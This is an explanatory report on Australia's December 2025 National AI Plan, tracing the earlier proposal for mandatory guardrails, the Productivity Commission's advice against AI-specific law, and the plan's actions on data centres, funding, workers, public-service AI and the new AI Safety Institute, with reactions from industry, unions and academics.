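# Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025: content, goals and reception

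## How Australia came to write the plan, 2019 to November 2025

The National AI Plan is the Australian Government's policy for artificial intelligence (AI). Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, released it on 2 December 2025 with Andrew Charlton, the Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' media release, *National AI Plan*, lists three goals: capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading its benefits and keeping Australians safe. The plan groups nine numbered actions under these goals. It relies on Australia's existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise regulators. Fifteen months earlier, the same Labor government, under a different industry minister, had proposed binding rules for high-risk AI and listed a dedicated AI law as an option.

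### Voluntary principles, then a promise of rules

On 7 November 2019 Scott Morrison's conservative government published eight AI Ethics Principles, which had no legal force. *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019) states that AI systems should benefit people and the environment, respect human rights, treat people fairly, protect privacy, work reliably and disclose when they affect someone. People should be able to challenge a significant decision, and someone should be accountable for the outcome. Karen Andrews, then the industry minister, announced that five companies would test the principles: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecoms company Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI (the department's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*).

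In June 2021 the Morrison government followed with *Australia's AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021), which was mostly about money and skills. In it, the minister Christian Porter put direct federal investment in AI since 2018 at almost half a billion dollars (Australian dollars, as throughout). The Action Plan focused on business adoption, talent, research on national problems, and "responsible and inclusive AI". It set up the National AI Centre, which helps businesses and charities adopt the technology. On responsible AI, the government promised to carry out the 2019 principles, support Australian values in international forums and promote the benefits of AI to the public.

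Labor won office in May 2022, and Ed Husic became Minister for Industry and Science. From 1 June to 4 August 2023 the government consulted on whether Australia had the right rules for AI, using a discussion paper called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. It published its response, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, on 17 January 2024. Almost all respondents wanted the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumers and academics were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. Respondents named at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying, including those for copyright and health.

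The government concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm before it happened. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses but put off choosing a legal instrument. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic also promised a voluntary safety standard and an expert group to help design the mandatory safeguards.

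### The mandatory guardrails of September 2024

On 5 September 2024, the government released a voluntary AI standard and a proposals paper on ten "mandatory guardrails" (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*). The proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, for two main reasons. Many Australian laws put obligations on the business that uses an AI system but not on the company that built it. Those laws also mostly deal with harm after it has occurred, whereas medicines regulation, for example, imposes safety duties before a product goes on sale.

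The guardrails would have bound both developers (those who design, build, train or adapt AI) and deployers (those who use it to provide a product or service). In high-risk settings they would have had to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with governance policies, staff roles and a strategy for complying with the law.
2. Identify risks to individuals, groups and society before the system goes into use, reduce them, and look out for new ones.
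3. Obtain training data legally, disclose its sources, check it for quality and bias, and secure the system against attack.
4. Test a model against measurable criteria before release and monitor it afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to search for dangerous capabilities.
5. Make sure that qualified people can understand the system's output, step in, and reverse a decision if necessary.
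6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and make best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system harms a way to complain and to contest its decisions.
8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a system's data, limits and risks to deployers, and deployers would report serious failures back.
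9. Keep technical records for the authorities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government.
10. Show compliance through a formal assessment before putting the system on the market, and repeat it periodically and after any significant change.

On the last point, the department left open whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator would do the assessing. A developer that certifies its own system faces much less scrutiny than one assessed by someone else.

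A system could count as high-risk because of its use. Organisations would have considered how severe and widespread the possible harm was to human rights, to physical or mental health and safety, to a person's legal position, to groups (including the collective rights of cultural groups), and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would qualify. An automated roster might, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties, but a tool that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses. The department thought a list might include harmless applications and asked for views on which approach was better.

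The department proposed a separate test for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. It would apply the guardrails to all of them, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model. Its definition covered any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, with no minimum size, so it would have included many modest models as well as the most powerful. The department asked whether a threshold based on computing power, or advice from a scientific panel, would be a better way to decide which models to cover.

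The government had three legal options. One was to amend existing laws one at a time and leave enforcement to the regulators that businesses already knew. This would cause the least disruption, but agencies might move at different speeds and adopt different definitions, and duties that applied before an AI system's release would be possible only where a law already allowed for them. Another was a framework law, which would put consistent definitions and guardrails in one statute. These would take effect only once Parliament had amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators might still lack power over developers.

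The remaining route was an AI Act, a single law for AI across the whole economy. The European Union adopted one in 2024 that bans some uses, puts duties on high-risk systems and sets further requirements for general-purpose models. An Australian Act would have defined high-risk AI, imposed the guardrails directly and given an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, the power to enforce them. The Act could have exempted sectors whose own laws already gave equivalent protection, such as medical-device software, following a bill then before the Canadian Parliament. The department expected this route to give the most consistent coverage and clear power to regulate developers. It also expected that establishing a regulator would take time and money, and saw a risk that the Act would duplicate existing law if the exemptions were badly drafted.

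The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, issued the same day, also had ten guardrails, closely aligned with the mandatory ones. The law firm Allens wrote in *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024) that the standard responded to feedback that companies wanted clearer and more consistent guidance. The department also told businesses that following the standard would help them prepare for future regulation. Consultation on the mandatory guardrails closed on 4 October 2024, and Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by 17 October.

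### A capability plan and a new minister

In December 2024 Husic started a second line of work, on economic growth. His announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *An Australian-first AI Plan to boost capability*, promised a National AI Capability Plan by the end of 2025, with objectives for investment, research and industrial strengths, skills, and economic resilience. Husic cited about 650 AI companies headquartered in Australia, $7 billion of foreign investment in Australian AI over the five years to 2023, and $2 billion of venture capital in 2023 alone. He also said that AI and automation could add up to $600 billion a year to Australia's GDP by 2030, a figure he had used eleven months earlier at the press conference on the interim response, *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*. That figure is an upper bound and includes automation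 generally, and the announcement gave no source for it. The September proposals paper had cited a far smaller range, $45 billion to $115 billion, for generative AI alone.

At that point the Capability Plan was separate from the guardrails, and Husic described it as a complement to the safety work. Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic's term as minister ended on 12 May and Ayres took over the industry and science portfolios. The National AI Plan that Ayres released in December covered both growth and safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had said it would hold targeted and public consultation on the Capability Plan, but its note of 2 December 2025 mentions only targeted consultation, including with industry, unions and civil society.

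### The Productivity Commission's advice

Between the election and the plan's release, the strongest official advice against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked it in December 2024 for reforms that would lift productivity through data and digital technology. In its interim report of August 2025, the commission told the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews had established where existing law fell short, Information Age reported in *AI laws should be a last resort*. Even then, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, the commission would have used the guardrails only for harms that neither existing regulation nor new technology-neutral law could deal with. Technology-neutral law, such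 as consumer and discrimination law, applies to conduct or harm whatever tool someone uses.

The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), sets out the reasoning most fully. The commission argued that existing rules already cover many of the harms AI can cause, so a regulator should first ask how much risk AI adds to a given activity compared with the status quo. If there is extra risk, better guidance or enforcement may be enough. If not, the government should amend existing law, and write AI-specific rules only if that fails too. The commission was worried about cost. The law firm Mallesons, in *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*, noted that it drew on economic evidence that Europe's data protection regulation had been expensive to implement and had reduced innovation. However, that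 evidence is about a privacy law, and it applies to AI guardrails only to the extent that the two impose similar burdens.

The commission based its estimate on other people's studies, which found that AI could raise multifactor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital together) by 0.5 to 13 per cent over ten years. After examining the studies' assumptions, the commission judged a gain above 2.3 per cent likely. It calculated that a 2.3 per cent gain would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent and, if population, working hours and employment stayed at current levels, add about $116 billion to GDP "over the next decade". A 0.5 per cent gain would add about $26 billion.

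The commission called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation with considerable uncertainty. The $116 billion appears to be the increase in annual GDP after ten years, not a cumulative total, because it is 4.3 per cent of about $2.7 trillion, roughly what the economy produces in a year. Husic's $600 billion a year would be more than a fifth of that output. Neither figure measures what guardrails would cost, because the commission estimated the benefit of AI, not how much of it would be lost to regulation.

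The final report is dated 10 December 2025, eight days after the plan came out, so only the interim advice could have influenced ministers before the release. The commission received more than 700 submissions on the interim report but kept its main position. Its productivity figures stayed the same, and it still treated AI-specific law as a last resort. It now named the EU's AI Act and the government's "previous proposal" for guardrails as examples of what to avoid, and welcomed the plan's reliance on existing law.

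### The case for binding rules

Supporters of an AI Act and of the guardrails disputed the commission's starting point. They argued that reviewing each law in turn would take time and leave people exposed in the meantime. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that gap analyses are worth doing, but that AI was entering critical fields too quickly to wait for them safely. The government had also already found gaps through its own consultations. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, by thirteen academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), agreed with the government that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) accepted that existing law might not adequately remedy some of the harms.

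The Human Technology Institute (2024), a centre at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that technology neutrality is only the default in Australian law, and that some statutes already target particular technologies. The department's paper had mentioned gene technology and nuclear technology as having their own rules. On this view, an AI Act would be a familiar kind of law for a technology with unusual risks.

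There was also an economic argument for regulation. The department had written in 2024 that low public trust was slowing AI adoption and, if so, credible safeguards could raise productivity. The commission agreed that trust mattered but thought existing law could provide it. The media workers' union MEAA objected to the commission's whole framing. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity flows through to real wages "increasingly tenuous".

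Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. The commission wanted regulators to demonstrate a specific gap before Parliament wrote AI-specific law. That approach works better for harms that a regulator can observe and then correct than for harms that are irreversible or that begin in a model's design, where the department had found that few Australian rules applied. The commission's better argument is that the 2024 proposal was too broad, because it would have put duties on every general-purpose model, whatever its size.

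### October and November 2025

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the guidance simplified and built on the standard's ten guardrails and the eight principles of 2019. Its six practices, which are also voluntary, cover accountability, impacts, risk management, information sharing, testing and human control. The old standard had closely matched the proposed mandatory rules, so a company that followed it was also preparing to comply with them. The new guidance does not closely match those rules.

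Later that month the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that would have let developers train AI on protected works without permission. Developers who copy protected material to train AI in Australia therefore still need a licence, unless an existing exception covers them. The Productivity Commission found in December that Australia's copyright settings made the country less attractive than others for training AI, but it too considered a change premature. It recommended spending three years monitoring the market for licences to open web material, creators' royalty income, and how foreign courts limit exceptions such as fair use.

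In November the government published a separate AI plan for the public service and announced the AI Safety Institute.

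## What the plan promised on investment, jobs and public services

Actions 1 to 3 of the plan cover infrastructure, local AI capability and investment, and Actions 4 to 6 cover business adoption, workers and public services. The government had already started most of the measures listed under these actions and was still considering several others. The table sorts the main measures according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' wording for each.

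| Action | Already under way | New or newly promised | Under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build smart infrastructure | Broadband upgrades, cybersecurity work, a survey of computing capacity | National data centre principles | Coordinated approvals for data centres that meet the principles |
| 2. Back Australian AI capability | More than $460 million in grants and programs | "AI Accelerator" grant round | A role for Australian-built models; wider access to public and private datasets |
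| 3. Attract investment | Help with approvals, promotion overseas | Cooperation agreements with AI companies | None named |
| 4. Scale AI adoption | National AI Centre (NAIC) guidance, AI Adopt Program | Transfer of AI Adopt to the NAIC | None named |
| 5. Support and train Australians | Training courses, scholarships, labour market research | Work with unions and employers on consultation; analysis of workplace law | New ways to prepare school leavers and graduates |
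| 6. Improve public services | GovAI, trials in schools, the public service AI plan | None beyond the public service plan | AI to cut the cost of legal services |

### Action 1: data centres, electricity and water

The government wants Australia to become a regional base for data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Its main new measure was a set of national principles, which it was writing with the states and territories. These would set out what the government expected of data centre operators, including new renewable energy and efficient cooling. The government was only "exploring" coordinated federal and state approvals for projects that met the principles. It published its expectations of data centres in March 2026.

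The largest figure in the plan is the more than $100 billion that companies could eventually invest in data centre projects announced between 2023 and 2025. The department named three of these companies. Microsoft announced $5 billion in October 2023 and Amazon $20 billion in June 2025. In October 2025 Firmus announced an initial $4.5 billion for its Project Southgate, which could grow to $73.3 billion. The three commitments add up to $29.5 billion, or $98.3 billion if Project Southgate reaches its full size, so about 70 per cent of the larger total depends on Firmus's later expansion.

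This is private money, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology professionals, told its members in *Australia's New National AI Plan* (2025) that the government was expanding infrastructure by investing in high-performance computing, data centres and submarine cables. Apart from broadband, the government's plan contains no public spending of that kind, and the two new cables it mentions are Google's.

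In 2024, data centres used about 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity from the National Electricity Market, the grid that serves the eastern and southern states. This was about 2 per cent of the grid's supply. The market operator is allowing for data centre demand to triple by 2030, to about 12 TWh. That would be about 6 per cent of 2024 supply, but a smaller share of 2030 supply if other demand also grows.

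Forecasts for later years are higher. GovTech Review's *Australia's National AI Plan* cites December 2025 modelling in which data centres use 8 to 11 per cent of the nation's electricity by 2035. The modelling was done by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, and the consultancy Baringa. Without extra renewables and storage, wholesale prices could rise by 26 per cent in New South Wales and 23 per cent in Victoria, and the grid's emissions by around 14 per cent. About 3.2 gigawatts of new renewables and 1.9 gigawatts of batteries could contain the price rises and offset the extra emissions. The effect on households therefore depends heavily on whether anyone builds that supply. In December the government was still talking about "encouraging best practice", which left open whether the principles would bind operators.

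The conservative opposition attacked the plan for having no energy plan for AI. In *Tim Ayres’ Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, O’Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) cited government modelling in which data centres reach 11 per cent of electricity demand in 2040, with coal and gas supplying part of the power. Three law academics, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), accepted in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released* that data centre companies would probably invest in renewables, but argued that growing demand was already helping to justify continued fossil fuel use. They also called the plan "remarkably silent" on water.

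In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), a collection of academics' comments, Sean Arisian of La Trobe Business School cited Sydney Water's indication that data centres could need 250 megalitres of water a day by 2035. That is about 91 billion litres a year and might raise total demand on its system by nearly 20 per cent. Arisian added that Australia has national ratings for energy efficiency but not for water, and that the plan set no binding targets or timelines. The department's discussion focuses on individual operators. It notes that conventional cooling can use tens of millions of litres a year and cites CDC Data Centres, whose closed-loop system uses almost none, as a good example. About 47 per cent of CDC's ownership is linked to the Commonwealth through two public investment funds, so the government has a financial interest in the industry for which it was writing principles.

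Scientists also complained about computing power for research. The government promised only to map existing capacity and identify gaps. Sue Keay, director of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Scimex that the gaps "have been obvious for years". She said in ChannelNews' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?* that Australia had not invested in upgrading its supercomputing facilities since 2018. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, wanted the government to turn the mapping into a ten-year investment strategy.

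### Action 2: the $460 million

The government put its funding for AI and related work at more than $460 million. The department's four items add up to $465.9 million:

- over $362 million in grants from the Australian Research Council, two medical research funders and the Cooperative Research Centres program, which pays for joint projects between researchers and businesses
- $47 million for the Next Generation Graduates Program, which offers postgraduate scholarships
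- $39.9 million to strengthen the AI industry, including an expansion of the NAIC
- $17 million for the AI Adopt Program, which advises small and medium businesses.

The department described all of this funding as "already available or committed". More than three quarters of it is grants for research and its commercialisation. The department did not say which years the total covers, so nobody can work out an annual figure from it.

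The plan also lists two figures larger than the $460 million. One is $1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, under the National Reconstruction Fund. The fund's corporation makes investments, such as the $32 million stake it bought in January 2025 in Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software analyses medical scans. The other is $950 million in AI-related activities that businesses registered under the Research and Development Tax Incentive over the two income years from 2022 to 2024. That is the value of the companies' own activities. The government contributes a tax offset on whatever part qualifies, and the plan gives no figure for that offset. Adding these figures to the $460 million would mix grants, investments and private spending.

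The one new funding measure was the AI Accelerator, a round of Cooperative Research Centres grants to help businesses and researchers commercialise AI. The department did not give a budget or an opening date. The Academy of Science welcomed the round, but other science bodies thought the overall commitment too small. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE, 2025) wrote that the plan set out existing initiatives without the necessary investment in skills or new AI industries. Ryan Winn, chief executive of Science & Technology Australia, called the existing investments "a drop in the ocean" compared with other countries' spending (Pollock, 2025, *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*).

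Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, compared the plan with the United Kingdom, where $48 billion of AI investment had been promised in a month. That total mixes public and private money, so it is better compared with Australia's data centre announcements than with the $460 million. Walsh made a narrower and more telling comparison when he noted that the UK had just announced $500 million for computing power for universities and startups, and that the Australian plan had no equivalent. The government argued in the plan's introduction that private capital was ready to invest and that its own job was to get the policy settings right. That answer is reasonable for commercial data centres but much weaker for research computing, where Keay and Jagadish were asking for something the companies had not offered to pay for.

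The government was also considering wider access to data for training AI. It might open the Australian Bureau of Statistics' economic datasets and large unstructured government datasets, and it would work with industry to "unlock" private data. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) accused the government of "unleashing AI training on public and private data with no guardrails". The department had attached some conditions. Its existing program looks for "non-sensitive" datasets, and the department promised to follow a framework that gives First Nations communities control over data about them. But it did not explain who would decide which private data to open, or on what terms. The October decision against a text and data mining exception protects copyright owners but does little for people whose personal information is held by companies.

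### Actions 3 and 4: investors and small businesses

Action 3 relies on existing agencies. The Investor Front Door and the Major Project Facilitation Agency help large projects through approvals, and Austrade, the trade promotion agency, looks for foreign investors. The government also said it was working towards agreements with leading AI companies. Ayres signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and with Microsoft on 23 April.

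The Business Council of Australia's *National AI Plan an important step forward* supported the plan's emphasis on infrastructure and investment. David Tuffley of Griffith University objected in the Scimex collection that the plan welcomed billions from Microsoft and Amazon without any competition policy, even though the investment might entrench their control of Australia's digital infrastructure. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney asked who would gain from the economic value AI creates, and warned that Australia could become a "digital colony" without enforceable safeguards. The government can block a foreign investment that is contrary to the national interest or national security, but this test does not determine how the gains from AI are shared.

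For small businesses, the plan moved the AI Adopt Program into the NAIC, which had published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October. The department was concerned about uneven uptake. By its figures, 29 per cent of regional organisations were adopting AI, compared with 40 per cent in cities, and about 40 per cent of First Nations people were digitally excluded. Cori Stewart, chief executive of ARM Hub, which runs one of the program's centres, told Pollock that coordination under the NAIC would give small firms practical support. Karen Sutherland of the University of the Sunshine Coast doubted that templates and pilot projects would close the regional gap without long-term, community-led training.

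Angad Soin of the accounting software company Xero raised a different objection in Dynamic Business, arguing that the emphasis on training misunderstood small businesses, whose owners are short of time. Xero sells software to those businesses and so benefits if the government subsidises tools instead of courses, but a free course is still of little use to an owner who has no time to take it.

### Action 5: workers, unions and employers

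The department listed about a dozen existing programs to train people in AI, from vocational courses to apprenticeships in the clean energy trades that data centres need. Josh Griggs, the Australian Computer Society's chief executive, welcomed the plan but wanted "a greater focus on skills investment".

The plan's section on consultation was more contentious. The government wrote that workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI, that employers should consult staff on the design of AI systems, and that staff should know how algorithms manage their work. It promised to work with unions and industry on this and to analyse whether workplace relations law was keeping up with the risks, but it did not propose a bill or set a date.

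The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, welcomed the plan. In the ACTU's *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* (2025), assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell said the plan "has workers' rights at its heart". The unions had asked for far more earlier in the year. The ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* called for a rule that employers must reach an agreement with their workforce, covering job security, retraining and privacy, before introducing AI, which the plan does not include. The plan also omits the new national authority and AI Act that would have backed those agreements.

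Employers worried about what the same passages might lead to. Bran Black, the Business Council's chief executive, wanted a full analysis of gaps in existing workplace protections before any proposal to extend them. The council pointed to a New South Wales bill that would give unions broad access to employers' digital systems, including personal data. The opposition called the plan "written by unions, for unions". The Minerals Council of Australia warned against letting unions veto technology, as *Australia ready to surf the AI wave* reported, although the plan provides only for consultation.

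Several academics thought the unions had won very little. Tuffley said the worker protections would remain aspirational without binding mechanisms. Goldenfein and colleagues observed that the government had chosen retraining over protecting existing conditions. Angela Kintominas, a law lecturer at the University of New South Wales, suggested that binding rules might include a right for workers to see, contest and delete data about themselves, a ban on abusive data collection, collective bargaining over AI, and more money for the workplace inspectorate.

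There is some evidence that consulting workers has practical benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations cited case studies from across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which often credited worker consultation as important to the success of AI projects. These studies cannot show whether compulsory consultation would work as well, because employers who choose to consult may also run their projects better in other ways.

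The government had also said that research by its labour market agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, would guide its work on skills. The Australian Industry Group and three other employer bodies welcomed the agency's approach to skills but rejected its first four recommendations, which they said would add bureaucracy by putting government in charge of the transition to AI. Action 5 does not mention those recommendations, so it does not settle the dispute.

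On 15 January 2026 the ACTU and Microsoft signed their own non-binding framework agreement on AI at work. The ACTU said it set a new benchmark for workers' rights in the technology sector. WSWS's *Australian unions strike deal with Microsoft to oversee AI transformation* (2026), from a socialist site hostile to the union leadership, called it a pro-corporate deal to legitimise replacing jobs with AI.

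### Action 6: AI in the public service

Action 6 mostly refers to a separate document, the Australian Government's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), which Finance Minister Katy Gallagher released on 12 November. It promises every public servant training, guidance and access to generative AI tools. Every agency gets a Chief AI Officer, a senior executive who promotes adoption. Many of the tools run through GovAI, an Australian-based platform that lets agencies build and host AI systems without each buying its own. iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* quoted Gallagher as saying that adoption was "not about replacing people".

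Unlike the $460 million, this program's funding was new. According to the Department of Finance's May 2026 briefing *APS AI Plan*, the 2025–26 mid-year budget update provided $225.2 million over four years. Of that, $166.4 million, almost three quarters, is for GovAI and its chat assistant, and $22.1 million is for training and workforce planning.

In the briefing, Finance also listed five of the 15 initiatives as complete, including guidance on public AI tools that the government had finished in October 2025, before it announced the plan. Agencies had appointed 42 Chief AI Officers by 22 May. Only 37 of these were at the 104 bodies that had to appoint one by 30 June, so the other 67 had less than six weeks left. The appointment was optional for another 74 government bodies with a separate corporate status. The chat assistant began a trial for up to 5,000 staff on 28 April. More than 19,000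 staff had completed the basic AI course in the nine months to March, and agencies had until December 2026 to introduce mandatory training.

Oversight moved more slowly. Gallagher had promised a committee to "review all high-risk use cases", but by May it had not met, and Finance described its advice as non-binding. Agencies must also publish statements about how they use AI, but Region (2026) reported in February that many were hard to find or uninformative.

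As an example of what AI could do for public services, the plan cites an estimate from the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. It suggests that AI triage, combined with the national lung cancer screening program, could raise the share of lung cancers found at stage 1 from 16 to 64 per cent. The estimate covers both measures together, so it does not show how much the AI would add.

### How the government would measure success

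In their foreword, Ayres and Charlton wrote that success would depend on how widely people shared the benefits, how far inequality fell, and how well the government supported workers and protected their rights. The department named the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Jobs and Skills Australia's reports and two NAIC publications as possible data sources. One NAIC publication tracks business adoption of AI, and the other tracks the AI industry. The department did not match any of these sources to the ministers' criteria. The adoption tracker, for example, could show that more small firms use AI without showing whether their staff are better off. Actions 1 to 6 set no numerical targets or deadlines.

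The UTS Human Technology Institute's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025) argued that the plan "commits the Government to action" and that the test would be how quickly it acted. The disclaimer at the front of the plan, however, states that the publication "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". This reads like standard legal protection and does not prove that ministers lacked serious intentions. But the plan sets no targets or dates, so the public has little to hold them to.

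### The plan against 103 AI capabilities

In June 2026 the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, published the most systematic outside comparison, *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026). It starts from the view that few countries can control all the AI they depend on, so it instead measures "agency", a country's power to shape its AI future. The institute divided AI into 103 capabilities, from minerals and data to regulation, and consulted more than 250 experts. It rated Australia's maturity and sovereignty in each capability, basing sovereignty on how far the country has control, access through partners, a choice of suppliers, and leverage over others. It then combined both ratings with the capability's global scarcity into a single agency score.

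Australia scored very high on eight capabilities, high on 58 and low on two, with the other 35 in between. A country can score well in a field where its industry is still young if other countries need what it has. The institute found that every significant commitment in the plan matched an area where the evidence favoured building, using or maintaining an advantage. It also defended leaving out some areas where Australia has little competitive advantage, such as chip manufacturing and frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time).

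Australia scored high or very high on 66 of the 103 capabilities, almost two thirds, so priorities chosen at random would often have matched a strength. The match between the plan's priorities and Australia's strengths also does not show that the government funded those priorities adequately. The institute listed computing for public purposes, inclusive adoption, culturally representative models and regulatory oversight as critical gaps.

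*Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the plan makes significant commitments on only two of the country's eight strongest capabilities, geospatial data and international influence. The other six are critical minerals, computer vision models and four kinds of data (health, environment and resources, population, and infrastructure). The government had mostly promised to explore its options on data.

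## How the plan proposed to manage risk without an AI Act

Actions 7 to 9 of the plan, which aim to keep Australians safe, rely on existing laws and regulators instead of the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on these actions, *Keep Australians safe*, puts no new legal duties on companies that build or use AI.

### Action 7: existing law first

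The department described its approach in general terms, but it amounts to a procedure with four steps:

1. Technology-neutral law applies first. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or an AI system made the decision.
2. Each regulator looks for AI harms in its own field, deals with those it can, and reports any gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute (AISI).
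3. The AISI tests AI systems, follows new capabilities and advises ministers and regulators.
4. If the advice shows a need, ministers amend the particular law or propose a targeted new one.

The table shows what was already binding in each field the department named, and what the government had yet to decide.

| Field | Binding in December 2025 | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Australian Consumer Law, for AI products as for any others | Minor clarifications, after talks with the states and territories |
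| Online safety | Industry codes under the Online Safety Act; criminal law on non-consensual deepfakes | More limits on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people; reforms on algorithmic bias |
| Privacy | Privacy Act 1988 | A modernised Act |
| Copyright | Existing law, with no text and data mining exception | Possible updates, under discussion with a reference group |
| Health care | Existing health regulation | A review of how AI affects it |
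| Medical devices | Rules on medical device software, including AI | No specific change named after the regulator's 2025 review |
| Crisis management | None: the national crisis framework is a policy, not a law | How the framework should deal with AI harms |

All the binding rules predate the plan, and the government set no dates for the pending changes. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute, quoted in AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released*, said the plan "uses all the right language" but that the government now had to act urgently, particularly on privacy.

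The chapter ends with the government promising that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms make more regulation necessary. The government does not specify what evidence would justify intervention, so ministers could act quickly or put off a decision without breaking the promise.

### Actions 8 and 9: guidance and diplomacy

Action 8 is almost entirely voluntary for business. Besides the six practices in the Guidance for AI Adoption, the National AI Centre had published a guide on AI-generated content that recommends visible labels, embedded watermarks and metadata. The 2024 guardrails would have legally required some such disclosure in high-risk settings. The department also promised to clarify how workplace, consumer, product liability and competition law apply to AI, because businesses were unsure who would be liable when something went wrong.

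Action 9 covers international cooperation. Australia had signed the Bletchley and Seoul AI summit declarations and the Paris summit statement, and it belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade was to lead a new strategy for Australia's international work on AI.

The plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) only once. The term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The plan calls AGI a "future prospect" and gives it as an example of an emerging threat on which national security agencies work with foreign partners, but none of the plan's domestic measures refer to it.

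### The AI Safety Institute

Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Australia had committed to creating one. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, said it would operate from his department, test and monitor AI models, and start work early in 2026. Charlton said the government preferred an institute to a set of rules because any rules written that day would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time".

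The plan gives the AI Safety Institute (AISI) two kinds of problem to work on. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how developers build and train it. The AISI would do technical research on these risks and share it with other governments, industry and academics. Downstream harms are the effects on people when someone uses the system. The AISI would pass information about these to the responsible regulators and help them act consistently.

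In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the plan described this as "supporting existing regulators" to ensure compliance. Neither document gives the institute power to demand access to a model, order a developer to change it, impose a fine or stop a release.

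The governing Australian Labor Party's website put the institute's funding at $29.9 million. A budget list in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* has $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about $7.5 million a year, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared Australia's funding with larger budgets overseas: about $11 million a year in Singapore, $50 million over five years in Canada, and $460 million for the United Kingdom's institute in its 2025 spending review.

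Some supporters wanted much more funding for the AISI. The blog Failure First reported a January 2026 survey by the think tank Good Ancestors in which 77 per cent of 139 AI safety professionals recommended an operating budget of at least $25 million. If that is an annual figure, as operating budgets usually are, it is more than three times what the AISI received. The respondents work in the field that would gain from the money, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists think the institute needs than of what the government should spend. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed up to $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations.

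Almost everyone welcomed the institute itself. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, called it one of the key measures experts had been asking for. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), for which Sadler was the spokesperson, called the institute a "great start" but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and a focused mission. Startup Daily listed the Business Council of Australia and the Tech Policy Design Institute among the institute's supporters.

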